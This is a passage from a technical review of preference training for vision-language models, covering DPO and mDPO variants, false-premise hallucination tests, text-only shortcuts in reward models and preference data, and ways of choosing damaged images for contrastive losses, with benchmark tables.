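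*Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) compares a model before and after DPO on prompts where evidence in an image conflicts with evidence in text. Before training, the model mostly followed whichever came last. It favoured the text by 69 percentage points when the image came first, and the image by 68 points when the text came first. DPO on 1,834 pairs shifted the model towards text in both cases, strengthening its preference for text in the first and slightly weakening its preference for the image in the second. Because the text here is a source of evidence in the prompt, the result concerns which source a model trusts and has little bearing on the style of its answers.

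### Questions with false premises

A question can contradict the picture. In *When Prompts Override Vision*, Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026) built a test called HalluScope from two sets of 3,000 photographs. For a photograph of a baseball game, they ask whether there is a bat (there is), a statue (there is not) or a baseball cap (there is not, though one would be likely). They then ask which logo is on the batter's cap. The right response is to point out that there is no cap.

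On one of the two sets, LLaVA-1.5-7B was right about 95% of the objects that were present and 91% of the random absent ones, but only 55% of the absent but likely ones. It rejected 6% of the false premises, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a newer model, rejected 65%. Such errors occur in models before any further preference training, so finding them in a DPO-trained model does not show that DPO caused them.

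Khayatan and colleagues reduced the errors with DPO on answer pairs alone. Their 20,000 training examples included descriptions, yes/no questions, and about twice as many questions with true premises as with false ones. LLaVA's rejection rate for false premises on HalluScope rose from 6% to 84%. Some of this increase came from the model denying things more often in general, since its accuracy on objects that were present fell from 95% to 87%.

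CP-Bench, another test with both kinds of premise, helps separate the two effects. If a model rejected premises at random, its accuracies on true and false premises would add up to about 100%, however often it rejected them. DPO changed LLaVA's accuracy from 100% to 75.5% on true premises and from 0.5% to 71.2% on false ones, which raised the total from about 100% to 147%. Qwen2-VL-7B's total rose from 107% to 139%. Both models became better at telling true premises from false ones, and they must have used the image to do so unless the wording of the questions revealed which premises were false. This is good evidence against the strongest version of the diagnosis, in which DPO on answer pairs can teach only style. The mixture of true and false premises in the training data probably helped, because a model could not fit it by always accepting or always rejecting the premise.

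Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Can Video LLMs Refuse to Answer?*, studied the same weakness in video models. One model correctly answered that a clip contained no cat, but named a breed when asked what breed the cat was. To produce such questions in bulk, they changed an object, a relation or an attribute in the description of a clip, and had GPT-4 write a question about the altered description. They tested three models on 300 of these unanswerable questions and 300 answerable ones. Before training, all three models had an F1 score of 0.00 for recognising unanswerable questions. One of them, VLM-RLAIF, had already been through reinforcement learning from AI feedback.

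The models did have some of the information they needed. Yoon and colleagues also split each question into simpler ones about whether the things it mentioned were in the clip, and treated a "no" as a refusal. This improved the results without any training, but the evaluation took six times as much computation.

They then trained each model on 30,000 unanswerable and 30,000 answerable questions, using either supervised fine-tuning or DPO.

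| Model | Training | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions wrongly declined | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video-LLaVA | fine-tuning | 66% | 50% | 47% |
| Video-LLaVA | DPO | 59% | 14% | 49% |
| VideoChat2 | fine-tuning | 85% | 25% | 51% |
| VideoChat2 | DPO | 71% | 9% | 54% |
| VLM-RLAIF | fine-tuning | 67% | 10% | 52% |
| VLM-RLAIF | DPO | 64% | 8% | 53% |

Wrong refusals are counted as a share of the answerable questions that each model answered correctly before training, when overall accuracy was between 22% and 25%. DPO produced slightly fewer correct refusals than fine-tuning and, in two of the three models, far fewer wrong ones. Fine-tuned Video-LLaVA refused half of the questions it had previously answered correctly, so much of its apparent improvement came from a general tendency to refuse. It was considerably more selective with DPO.

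That selectivity may come partly from the wording of the questions. GPT-4 wrote the unanswerable test questions, while the answerable ones came from ActivityNet-QA, an existing dataset. The training questions also came from two different sources. A model could therefore learn to recognise GPT-4's phrasing and decline those questions without using the clip. Yoon and colleagues could test this by pairing the unanswerable questions with clips that do contain the missing object, relation or attribute. A model that relied on the wording would still refuse to answer.

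## Audits of preference data and reward models for text-only shortcuts

A text-only shortcut is a pattern in the wording of answers that predicts which one the annotators chose, whatever the image shows. A simple way to look for one is to train a model on preference data with the images deleted and measure how often it picks the chosen answer. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) did this with three image preference datasets in *The Devil Is in the Details* and found accuracies between 85% and 99.5%.

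### Where a preference for style can enter

A shortcut can appear even if every label is correct. In MM-RLHF, people rank answers written by a fixed set of models. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *DT2IT-MRM* that the preferred answers then tend to come from the stronger models, which creates the difference in source described earlier. They describe a related problem in the data for IXC-2.5-Reward, a multimodal reward model, where a single model wrote the rejected answers in some parts of the data.

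Other datasets make each preference pair by editing one answer to produce the other. In RLHF-V, people correct a model's answer, and the correction is always preferred to the original. In POVID, GPT-4V adds hallucinations to a reference answer, and the altered version is always rejected. The labels are reliable, but the editing may leave traces in the text.

The labeller can also add a bias. VLFeedback uses GPT-4V, which receives the image, to compare four answers to each question. According to *DT2IT-MRM*, such a judge is unreliable on questions it could not answer itself, and its choice can depend on the order of the answers. If a judge cannot tell which answer fits the image, it has little basis for choosing except plausibility and wording. A judge that never receives the image or video has the same problem with every detail missing from its text.

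### Reward models trained and tested without images

Li and colleagues built their reward models from InternVL2-8B, an open multimodal model, by replacing the layer that predicts words with one that outputs a single score. They trained a separate model on each of three datasets, VLFeedback (about 79,000 instructions), POVID (16,000) and RLHF-V (5,000), and tested each model on held-out examples with different images. Accuracy is the percentage of pairs in which the chosen answer gets the higher score, so random guessing would give 50%.

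| Images in training | Images in testing | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 87.1 | 100.0 | 87.0 | – |
| no | no | 85.4 | 99.5 | 85.5 | 1.2 |
| no | yes | 86.2 | 99.8 | 84.0 | 1.4 |
| yes | no | 82.5 | 98.8 | 84.3 | 2.8 |

Removing the images from both training and testing lowered scores by only 1.2 points on average. Reward models trained with images, as is usual, lost only 2.8 points on average when tested without them (bottom row). The largest loss was 4.6 points, on VLFeedback.

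The accuracies also help estimate how much a text-only preference weakens the training signal. A well-calibrated text-only model that is right 85% of the time, as on VLFeedback, leaves an average gradient weight of at most 0.25, half the starting value, so VLFeedback still provides some training signal for using the image. At POVID's 99.5%, the weight is about 0.01. Wang and colleagues took the pairs for their no-image DPO run from VLFeedback, the collection made for Silkie, and its high text-only accuracy may be one reason that run did so well.

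High text-only accuracy does not prove that style decides the label. An answer may contradict itself, ignore the question or describe something absurd, and a text-only model would be right to mark it down. But such judgements should also hold for other collections, so Li and colleagues tested each reward model on all three. These are the results with images:

| Trained on | Tested on VLFeedback | Tested on POVID | Tested on RLHF-V |
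|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 87.1 | 89.5 | 69.0 |
| POVID | 60.0 | 100.0 | 47.8 |
| RLHF-V | 67.5 | 75.0 | 87.0 |

Average accuracy fell from 91.4% on familiar data to 68.1% on shifted data, and the model trained on POVID did slightly worse than guessing on RLHF-V. The amount of training data explains little of this drop. A model trained on only 3,000 VLFeedback instructions averaged 78.8% on the other two collections, close to the 79.3% of a model trained on the full set and well above the POVID model's 53.9%.

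Answer length is an obvious possible shortcut. The chosen answer is the longer one in 31.5% of POVID's training pairs but in 67.8% of RLHF-V's, so a model that learned from POVID to prefer shorter answers would be wrong on about two thirds of RLHF-V's pairs. Yet when Li and colleagues balanced the test sets for length, the text-only models lost only a little accuracy on data similar to their training data. They trace a subtler cue to how POVID adds hallucinations. Its rejected answers often include descriptive details that the question did not ask for, and the models learn to treat such details as a sign of a bad answer. After Li and colleagues slightly reworded both answers in one example, neither the text-only model nor the one with images scored the correct answer higher.

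Transfer could also be poor because human correctors and GPT-4V apply different standards. To connect the losses to wording, Li and colleagues used each text-only model to split the unfamiliar test pairs by whether it got them right. The reward model with images was on average 39.5 points less accurate on the pairs the text-only model got wrong, with a range from 14.2 to 57.5 points across the six combinations. Some of this gap would exist without any shortcut, because mislabelled and ambiguous pairs are hard for both models.

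Their correction gives better evidence. It trains a text-only model alongside the main one and multiplies the main model's loss on each pair by

w = L_text / (L_text + L_image),

where L_text is the text-only model's loss on that pair and L_image is the main model's. If the losses are 0.05 and 0.20, the weight is 0.2 and the pair has little influence. If they are 1.2 and 0.3, the weight is 0.8. Li and colleagues show that, for well-trained models, w is roughly 1/(2 − ρ), where ρ is the proportion of the uncertainty left by the text that the image removes. The typical weight therefore runs from 0.5, when the image adds nothing, to 1, when it settles the question. The text-only model is needed only during training.

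This raised average accuracy on shifted data from 68.1% to 78.5% but lowered it on familiar data from 91.4% to 90.2%. Versions with two and four billion parameters gained 6.4 and 6.8 points on shifted data. Only the weights differed, while the pairs and starting model stayed the same, which suggests that text-only shortcuts caused a good part of the original failure.

*Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) describes a more direct test, PreferenceHack. Each image has one correct and one incorrect description, and GPT-4o-mini rewrites the incorrect one, for example by making it longer, while keeping the error. A reward model that prefers the rewritten description to the correct one is favouring wording over the image.

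### Pairs matched for length and style

In *VaPR*, Wadhawan, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2025) tried to remove these cues from the data. Their chosen answers are reference answers from LLaVA's fine-tuning data. GPT-4o made the rejected answers by changing only the words that matter to the question, for example "four planes" to "six planes". The 30,000 pairs cover tasks such as counting, colours and spatial relations. People checked 500 of them and found that 97% met the criteria.

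Wadhawan and colleagues compared their preference pairs with those in four earlier collections, HA-DPO, POVID, RLAIF-V and CSR. Edit distance is the number of words to insert, delete or replace to turn one answer into the other.

| Collection | Average edit distance | Average length difference (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| VaPR | 6 | 3 |
| POVID | 30 | 16 |
| HA-DPO | 49 | 18 |
| RLAIF-V | 62 | 15 |
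| CSR | 97 | 27 |

Chosen and rejected answers in VaPR are close in length, but one may still be longer more often than the other. Wadhawan and colleagues report that the chosen answer is longer in 21% of pairs and the rejected one in 79%. The 79% probably includes ties, since changing "four" to "six" leaves the length the same. The average gap in that group is about one token, so length would be a weak cue at most.

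They used DPO to train six models from three families. Averaged over ten benchmarks, the relative gains were 6.5% for LLaVA-1.5, 4.0% for Qwen2-VL and 1.5% for the stronger Qwen2.5-VL. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the average score rose from 43.8 to 46.0. Half of that rise came from LLaVA-in-the-Wild, a set of open-ended questions, where the score rose from 64.8 to 76.2. Gains were small on tests that are more visual. The score rose from 62.1 to 62.9 on CV-Bench, which covers counting and spatial relations, and from 12.7 to 14.5 on NaturalBench, an adversarial test with paired images and questions. It fell from 85.9 to 85.4 on POPE, which asks whether objects are present.

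Supervised fine-tuning on VaPR lowered all ten of this model's scores, so the gains evidently came from the contrast between preferred and rejected answers. The trained models also answered "yes" less often on NaturalBench, and tended to answer "no" more than "yes". Wadhawan and colleagues attribute this to better perception, but a general shift towards answering "no" would produce similar results.

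During DPO on POVID, the model soon ranked every training pair correctly, as expected if the text alone reveals the label in 99.5% of cases. On VaPR, it improved gradually and never ranked every pair correctly. The POVID-trained LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 70.1 on LLaVA-in-the-Wild and 13.1 on NaturalBench, between the original model and the VaPR-trained one on both. However, the two datasets differ in their mix of tasks as well as in style. Training on VaPR's chosen answers twice, once with the matched rejected answers and once with longer or reworded versions containing the same errors, could isolate the effect of style.

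*DT2IT-MRM* also objects to injected errors, arguing that reward models learn the typical differences between edited and original answers and then generalise poorly. Matching the answers' length does not rule this out, because GPT-4o edits the text without seeing the image and may choose less typical details. Training a text-only reward model on VaPR, as Li and colleagues did on POVID, would show how much of this shortcut remains.

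Zhang and colleagues instead have a single model, picked at random from six for each question, write all the candidate answers. GPT-5.2 scores these against a reference answer, once side by side and once separately, and they keep only the pairs that come out in the same order both times. If all the answers are good, the same model writes worse ones from a noisy copy of the image. If all are bad, a randomly chosen commercial model writes a better one, so those pairs still contain answers from different models. *Debiasing Multimodal Large Language Models via Noise-Aware Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) also degrades one kind of input, so that the model relies too heavily on the other when it writes an answer.

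To compare their data with older collections, the *DT2IT-MRM* team trained reward models on equal numbers of pairs:

| Training data | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | MM-RLHF-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-RLHF, 50,000 pairs | 51.2 | 75.7 | 94.7 |
| *DT2IT-MRM*, 50,000 pairs | 75.9 | 78.0 | 77.1 |
| VLFeedback, 317,000 pairs | 63.4 | 74.9 | 81.8 |
| *DT2IT-MRM*, 317,000 pairs | 77.9 | 79.1 | 80.6 |

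The model trained on MM-RLHF did very well on the benchmark of the same name, which has only 170 examples, but barely better than guessing on VL-RewardBench. This resembles the failure that Li and colleagues found. A learned style could explain it, but so could other differences between the collections, including the questions, the judge and the use of reference answers. The comparison shows that the new data work better overall, but it doesn't measure textual style bias.

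### Judging video answers from captions

Labelling video is expensive because the judge has to process many frames. Zhang, Gui and colleagues (2024) avoided this by giving the judge a caption instead of the video when they trained LLaVA-Hound, a model based on Video-LLaVA (*Direct Preference Optimization of Video Large Multimodal Models from Language Model Reward*).

For the LLaVA-Hound data, GPT-4V wrote detailed captions for 900,000 videos from ten evenly spaced frames each, and ChatGPT turned some of these captions into questions with reference answers. A fine-tuned video model then answered each of 20,000 questions six times. ChatGPT scored each answer from 1 to 5 using the question, the reference answer and the caption. Each preference pair consisted of a chosen answer that scored at least 3 and a rejected answer to the same question that scored below 3. This produced about 17,000 pairs,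 and the scoring cost less than $20. Ding and colleagues also use LLaVA-Hound data in PaMi-VDPO.

Since the same model wrote both answers, the pairs avoid the difference in source that affects MM-RLHF. Their weak point is the caption, which GPT-4V writes from only ten frames. It may miss a brief action or the order of two quick ones, and it may also leave out visible details. If the caption says only that a cook puts down a metal container, ChatGPT cannot tell whether the surface is wood or marble. It might accept a false detail because it sounds plausible, or penalise a true one because the caption does not mention it.

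The damage is limited because ChatGPT also wrote the questions and reference answers from the captions, so the caption usually contains the main point. The problem is greater for the extra details in a long answer, where a video model also has the most room to hallucinate.

Zhang and colleagues checked the method by having GPT-4V score answers directly from the frames. They obtained scores for both answers to questions about 490 videos. GPT-4V's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the caption-based scores, and the two judges preferred the same answer in more than 70% of cases, excluding ties. Zhang and colleagues call this "robust alignment" in the abstract, but write in the discussion that the findings "cautiously support" the use of caption-based scores for evaluation. The second description fits the results better, since a correlation of 0.47 accounts for only about 22% of the variance.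 GPT-4V also wrote the captions, so it is not an independent check and could misread a frame the same way twice. A comparison with people who had watched the clips would be more convincing.

DPO on these pairs raised average accuracy on three existing video question sets from 62.7% to 70.8%. Zhang and colleagues also built new tests from captions, with ChatGPT as the judge and a score of 3 as the threshold for a correct answer. The same judge and threshold had separated the chosen answers from the rejected ones. On the new questions for MSVD, a collection of short clips, accuracy rose from 67.0% to 73.6%, but the average score rose only from 3.09 to 3.12. If the scores are whole numbers, moving that many more answers from 2 to 3 would by itself add almost 0.07, so either more answers must have received the lowest score or fewer must have received a 4 or 5. On this test, DPO seems to have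 helped the model clear the judge's threshold without making its answers much better on average.

### A video model as its own judge

In *ISR-DPO*, Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2024) trained a video model iteratively, starting with LLaVA-Hound's fine-tuned model and preference data. They used the same 17,000 videos and questions in every later iteration. Each time, the model wrote two answers to every question, picked the better one, and was trained on the result with DPO. The final model came from the ninth iteration.

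Ahn and colleagues say that a video model judging its own answers tends to rely more on linguistic knowledge than on the video, and that it favours longer answers. Their method gives the judge a written description of the clip, which the model produces from the video and its own description from the previous round.

Ahn and colleagues cite earlier work for the first claim, and their own evidence for it is indirect. On 100 questions, the judge model's choices matched those of human annotators 59% of the time without descriptions and 75% of the time with them. The sampling margin on 59% is about ten points either way, so the judge without descriptions may have been close to guessing. That would make it a poor judge, but not necessarily one biased towards linguistic knowledge. The improvement is more suggestive, because the judge did better when it had the content in words, even though the description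 came from the same model and clip and so contained no new visual information. They could test the claim directly by replacing the clip with another and checking whether the judge still made the same choices.

The claim about length has better support. Over the rounds, the chosen answers became longer without descriptions than with them, and also longer relative to the rejected answers. When asked about an athlete doing a long jump, the ninth model trained without descriptions wrote a long paragraph about a sprint, while the one trained with descriptions gave a shorter answer and suggested the long jump.

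Self-judging without descriptions still improved benchmark scores. On questions about ActivityNet clips, accuracy rose from 75.6% for the initial model to 82.0% after training without descriptions and 83.0% after training with them. Across seven sets of questions, the descriptions added 0.3 to 2.3 points. However, these are LLaVA-Hound's caption-based tests, so a preference for longer or more detailed answers could affect both the training labels and the scores.

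### How the fault reaches reinforcement learning

If a reward model favours a certain style, reinforcement learning makes that style more common in the trained model's answers. These answers may also be quite different from the reward model's training data, and Li and colleagues found that reward models can be much less accurate on unfamiliar data.

The harm depends on how the preferred style relates to accuracy. Suppose 30% of a model's answers are long, and 40% of the long answers and 60% of the short ones are accurate. The following table gives the results of applying the formula for the best policy under a reward model, with β = 1.

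| Reward | Long answers | Accurate answers |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 30% | 54% |
| 1 for accuracy | 26% | 76% |
| 2 for length | 76% | 45% |
| 1 for accuracy and 2 for length | 72% | 69% |

Rewarding length alone makes the model less accurate because longer answers contain more errors. In the bottom row, the reward model gives length twice as much weight as accuracy, but training still makes the model more accurate. A shortcut in the reward model can therefore reduce the improvement from training without making the model worse than it was before.

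Li and colleagues warn about this danger in reinforcement learning, but their experiment uses a simpler procedure in which InternVL2-8B generated 64 answers to each question and a reward model picked one. GPT-4o rated the chosen answers on MM-Vet, a test of general visual abilities, on LLaVA-Bench, and on a version of MMHalBench in which the judge receives the image.

| Reward model | MM-Vet | LLaVA-Bench | MMHalBench with images |
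|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.4 | 73.3 | 3.26 |
| VLFeedback, standard | 49.0 | 80.5 | 3.70 |
| VLFeedback, corrected | 50.2 | 84.7 | 3.74 |
| POVID, standard | 46.7 | 69.6 | 3.43 |
| POVID, corrected | 47.3 | 73.8 | 3.71 |
| RLHF-V, standard | 39.9 | 73.1 | 3.55 |
| RLHF-V, corrected | 44.5 | 79.6 | 3.61 |

Compared with no selection, choosing answers with the standard reward model trained on RLHF-V lowered InternVL2-8B's score on MM-Vet, and choosing them with the one trained on POVID lowered its score on LLaVA-Bench. The correction removed both drops. But all three standard reward models improved the hallucination rating, so even a reward model with strong text-only shortcuts can help somewhat against hallucination.

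A reward model's preferences can also carry over to a model trained with DPO. In *DT2IT-MRM*, Zhang and colleagues used different reward models to build preference pairs for LLaVA-OneVision-7B. Its MMHalBench rating rose from 2.93 before training to 3.11 with pairs from IXC-2.5-Reward, whose data they criticise for style bias, and to 3.18 with pairs from their own reward model. The difference of 0.07 between the two means very little on 96 questions. The gap was much larger on LLaVA-Wilder, which has open-ended questions, with scores of 64.4 for IXC-2.5-Reward's pairs and 73.3 for those from their own model.

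Checking only the final answer, as in the GRPO experiments described earlier, avoids a learned preference for style, but it gives full credit to a response that misreads the image and still reaches the right result. *DT2IT-MRM* similarly criticises preference data built from final-answer checks, because these checks overlook errors in the reasoning. In the two long runs by Ye and colleagues, the model became worse at reading named points as its geometry scores rose, so rewarding final answers can leave perception errors in place or even add to them.

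Scoring each answer with and without the image, and using the difference as the reward, would reward dependence on the image and remove much of the credit for style. But a confident misreading also depends on the image, so the reward would still need a separate check that the answer is correct.

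## Training trials that compare images as well as answers

After their no-image experiment, Wang and colleagues (2024) changed the DPO loss so that the model also has to compare images. Their method, mDPO, keeps the ordinary answer pairs and adds pairs with the same question and answer but different images. Much of the later work concerns which image to use for the comparison.

### How mDPO works

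Each training example starts as an ordinary preference pair, with an image, a question q, a chosen answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l. Wang and colleagues make a damaged copy of the image. The original, m_w, becomes the chosen image and the damaged copy, m_l, the rejected one. The loss for this visual preference pair has the same form as the DPO loss, with the two images in place of the two answers:

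L_image = −log σ( β log[ π_θ(y_w|m_w,q) / π_ref(y_w|m_w,q) ] − β log[ π_θ(y_w|m_l,q) / π_ref(y_w|m_l,q) ] ).

Both sides of the preference pair contain the same answer, so the model cannot use its length, vocabulary or tone to identify the chosen side. If training makes the answer more likely by the same factor with both images, the two implicit rewards are equal and the loss is −log σ(0) = log 2, or about 0.693. The loss also starts at this value, so training can lower it only through changes that depend on the image.

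The second addition is the reward anchor, which discourages training from making the chosen answer less likely:

L_anchor = −log σ( β log[ π_θ(y_w|m_w,q) / π_ref(y_w|m_w,q) ] − δ ).

Wang and colleagues set δ to 0 and add the two new losses to the standard DPO loss with equal weight.

In the container example, suppose the reference model gives "on a wooden surface" a log-probability of −12 with the original image and −14 with the damaged one. With β at 0.1, training could have these effects:

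| Change in the answer's probability | Original image | Damaged image | Image-pair loss | Anchor loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (start of training) | −12 | −14 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Rises equally with both images | −7 | −9 | 0.693 | 0.474 |
| Rises with the original, falls with the damaged image | −7 | −19 | 0.313 | 0.474 |
| Falls with both, further with the damaged image | −17 | −29 | 0.313 | 0.974 |

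In the last row, the true answer has become less likely with the original image, but the image-pair loss is as low as in the row above. Only the anchor distinguishes the two cases. The initial gap of 2 between the images doesn't affect the loss, because both implicit rewards start at zero. So even a model that already uses the image well starts at a loss of 0.693, and it can lower that loss only by becoming more sensitive to damage to the image.

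An unconditional preference leaves the image-pair loss close to log 2 (about 0.693), but not always equal to it, because the partition function Z can differ between the images. In the earlier example, training multiplied the odds of a polished answer by 9. If the reference model gave polished answers 60% of the time with the original image and 50% with the damaged one, the loss for a polished answer would be 0.701.

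The image-pair loss also has a possible shortcut. It contains only the chosen answer, so a model could lower the loss by making any answer less likely whenever the image looks damaged, without checking the answer against the scene. The model still needs the ordinary DPO loss to learn which of two answers is true.

### Results on Bunny and LLaVA-1.5

Wang and colleagues trained Bunny-v1.0-3B and LLaVA-1.5-7B on the same 10,000 pairs with DPO and with mDPO. The hallucination rates in this table are the percentages of image descriptions that name an absent object.

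| Model | Training | MMHalBench rating | Object HalBench hallucination rate | AMBER hallucination rate | AMBER object coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny-3B | none | 2.11 | 43.0 | 64.9 | 75.6 |
| Bunny-3B | DPO | 2.28 | 44.3 | 58.9 | 74.1 |
| Bunny-3B | mDPO | 2.96 | 27.0 | 37.7 | 67.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | none | 2.19 | 54.7 | 34.7 | 51.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | DPO | 2.14 | 49.0 | 34.5 | 55.1 |
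| LLaVA-1.5-7B | mDPO | 2.39 | 35.7 | 24.5 | 52.4 |

The description tests give the best evidence for mDPO. On Object HalBench, its hallucination rate was 17 points below DPO's for Bunny and 13 points below for LLaVA, and the standard error of a difference between two such rates on 300 descriptions is about four points. On MMHalBench, mDPO scored 0.68 higher than DPO for Bunny, which is probably a real difference, but its 0.25 advantage for LLaVA could be chance. DPO raised LLaVA's hallucination rate on that test from 57% to 65%, while mDPO lowered it only slightly, to 54%.

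Bunny's descriptions lost detail after mDPO, covering 67.4% of the annotated objects, down from 75.6% before training. Shorter or more cautious descriptions would lower both coverage and hallucination, so some of Bunny's improvement may come from describing less. LLaVA's coverage rose slightly after mDPO, which makes this explanation less likely for that model.

Bunny trained without the image-pair loss had an MMHalBench rating of 2.36 and an Object HalBench rate of 40.3%. Without the anchor instead, they were 2.50 and 34.3%. Compared with plain DPO, the anchor alone added 0.08 to the rating, the image-pair loss alone added 0.22, and the two together added 0.68. They might work better together because, without the anchor, the model can lower the image-pair loss while making the true answer less likely, as in the last row of the worked example. Sampling error on 96 questions could also account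 for part of the extra gain.

About half of mDPO's advantage over DPO for Bunny on MMHalBench came from the twelve questions with false premises. Bunny's rating on these was 0.83 before training, 1.50 after DPO and 4.17 after mDPO. Both methods used the same answer pairs, so mDPO's added losses evidently made a difference. But image pairs are not necessary for learning to reject false premises, since Khayatan and colleagues taught this with answer pairs that included false-premise questions. The rating would also rise if the model became more likely to contradict any question, and MMHalBench has no matched questions with true premises to rule that out. On questions about attributes, such as colour, mDPO lowered Bunny's rating slightly further than DPO had, to 3.08.

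Wang and colleagues also asked experts to compare Bunny's answers on MMHalBench after training with DPO and with mDPO. The experts rated the mDPO answer as equal or better in 89% of cases.

### Which damaged image to use

Wang and colleagues tried four ways to produce the rejected image for Bunny. The first row of this table shows the run without an image-pair loss.

| Rejected image | MMHalBench rating | Object HalBench hallucination rate |
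|---|---|---|
| None | 2.36 | 40.3 |
| A random image | 2.81 | 40.7 |
| Crop 0–20% | 2.96 | 27.0 |
| Crop 20–50% | 2.92 | 33.7 |
| MoCo v2 augmentation | 2.82 | 32.3 |

"Crop 0–20%" could mean removing up to 20% of the image or keeping at most 20% of it. The second reading is more likely, because Wang and colleagues say the result contains insufficient visual information, which would be an odd description of an image that is still at least 80% complete. A square crop that keeps 10% of a 336 by 336 pixel image is about 106 pixels wide. Under this reading, "Crop 20–50%" keeps more of the scene and does less damage.

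Random images appear too easy to reject. If the original shows a kitchen and the rejected image shows a beach, the model can lower the loss by learning that answers about kitchens do not fit beaches. The pair soon stops affecting training, and the model may never need to check what the container stands on. On Object HalBench, random images gave no improvement over training without image pairs.

MoCo v2 augmentation, which comes from research on image representations, has the opposite problem because its changes, such as recolouring and blurring, are meant to preserve the content. The container may still be clearly visible on the wooden surface, so the loss penalises an answer that is still true. A small crop usually keeps some of the original's colours and textures but loses much of the evidence, so the model has to rely on finer differences than those between a kitchen and a beach. The rating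 differences among the four methods on MMHalBench are too small to rank them, but the 14-point gap between random images and small crops on Object HalBench is much larger than sampling error.

Some crops probably still support the answer, and another test fits this explanation. When Wang and colleagues added an anchor that pushed the rejected answer below its reference probability, the Object HalBench rate rose from 27.0% to 29.3%. When they also pushed the chosen answer below its reference probability with the damaged image, the rate rose to 34.7%. It may be better to teach the model that an answer fits the damaged image less well than the original, instead of teaching it that the answer is wrong.

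### Several rejected images at once

A single rejected image can differ from the original in a way that teaches the model little. *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses three rejected images. Its method, MISP-DPO, takes them from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. CLIP converts each image and the question into vectors. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes its input with a few active features, then analyses how each candidate differs from the original. The method favours images with large differences that the autoencoder reconstructs poorly, and chooses three that differ from one another. For a photograph of a fruit cake, the selected images included differently decorated cakes and other food such as sandwiches.

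The loss for the three images is

L = log(1 + e^a₁ + e^a₂ + e^a₃),

where each a is the answer's implicit reward with a rejected image minus its implicit reward with the original. If training changes the answer's probability equally with all four images, every a is zero and the loss stays at log 4, about 1.386. This corresponds to log 2 in mDPO.

Li and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B and two Qwen2.5-VL models on RLHF-V with MISP-DPO, DPO and mDPO. They also tested CHiP, a 2025 method that combines image comparisons with preferences at several levels of the text. A different judge, GPT-4.1-mini, gave the MMHalBench ratings, so they are not comparable with those above. MMVP contains questions about pairs of images that look different but have similar CLIP vectors.

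| Model | Training | MMHalBench rating | HallusionBench accuracy | MMVP accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | none | 2.78 | 47.7 | 60.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | DPO | 3.29 | 55.6 | 62.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | mDPO | 2.99 | 47.3 | 58.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | CHiP | 3.13 | 52.0 | 52.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | three random images | 3.42 | 55.9 | 60.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | MISP-DPO | 3.51 | 57.5 | 63.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | none | 4.61 | 70.5 | 77.7 |
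| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | DPO | 4.92 | 69.9 | 78.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | mDPO | 5.01 | 67.4 | 76.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | CHiP | 5.02 | 66.1 | 77.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | three random images | 4.75 | 70.2 | 78.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MISP-DPO | 5.05 | 71.2 | 79.0 |

Plain DPO did better than mDPO on HallusionBench and MMVP with both models, and its average relative improvement across all the benchmarks was higher for all three. These results are hard to reconcile with the view that answer pairs alone teach the model little about images, and they show that adding an image comparison does not always give better results than DPO.

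However, the comparison may be unfair to mDPO, because it tested only one version of the method with one group of settings. Li and colleagues used β = 0.5 for their own method, which did worse at 0.1, but kept mDPO at its original setting of 0.1. They also describe their mDPO baseline as using an image altered with diffusion noise, whereas Wang and colleagues got their best results with crops.

MISP-DPO's advantage over DPO was small on the tests that depend most on the image. On HallusionBench it was 1.9 points for LLaVA and 1.3 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and on MMVP it was 0.3 and 1.0. Its average relative improvement for LLaVA was 30.1%, against 21.1% for DPO, but these averages depend heavily on low starting scores. On one HallusionBench measure, DPO raised LLaVA's accuracy from 12.3% to 22.6%, a relative improvement of 84%.

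How the three images were chosen mattered more than how many were used. With randomly chosen images, the average improvement was about one point higher than DPO's for LLaVA but about four points lower for each Qwen model. Three selected images worked better than one or two, and using more than three did not improve results further.

### Hiding the important part of the image

Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PEA-DPO*, try to remove the most important visual evidence from an image. They cover a random 9% of the image, repeat this 30 times with different masks, and keep the version whose CLIP vector is least similar to the original's. The masks are all the same size, so they take the largest drop in similarity as a sign that the mask covers something important.

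They trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with a modified loss on 22,000 answer pairs and 13,000 images. The loss uses the average log-probability per token (a word or word piece), without a reference model, and stops training on a pair once the difference in that average reaches a target. The target for image pairs is 4.5, which requires the mask to make each token about 90 times less likely on average. Common words such as "the" can hardly become that much less likely, so the image-pair loss probably stays active for most pairs.

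The model's MMHalBench rating rose from 2.11 to 3.02, and its AMBER hallucination rate fell from 36.4% to 10.3%. The 2.39 rating that Feng and colleagues list for mDPO comes from Wang and colleagues, who used different training data. The comparison also has no plain DPO run on the new data, so it does not show how much better the method is than mDPO or plain DPO.

The ablation is more useful because it keeps the data the same. If a minus sign marks the loss that was removed, as is usual, training on answer pairs alone raised the rating from 2.11 to 2.81, and training on image pairs alone raised it to 2.44. Using both raised it to 3.02, so most of the gain was available without image comparisons. Adding image pairs to the answer pairs also lowered the share of mentioned objects that were absent from the image, from 2.5% to 1.9% on AMBER.

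They also compared ways of damaging the image:

| Rejected image | MMHalBench rating | AMBER hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Selected mask over 9% | 3.03 | 10.3 |
| Random blocks over 30% | 2.64 | 14.1 |
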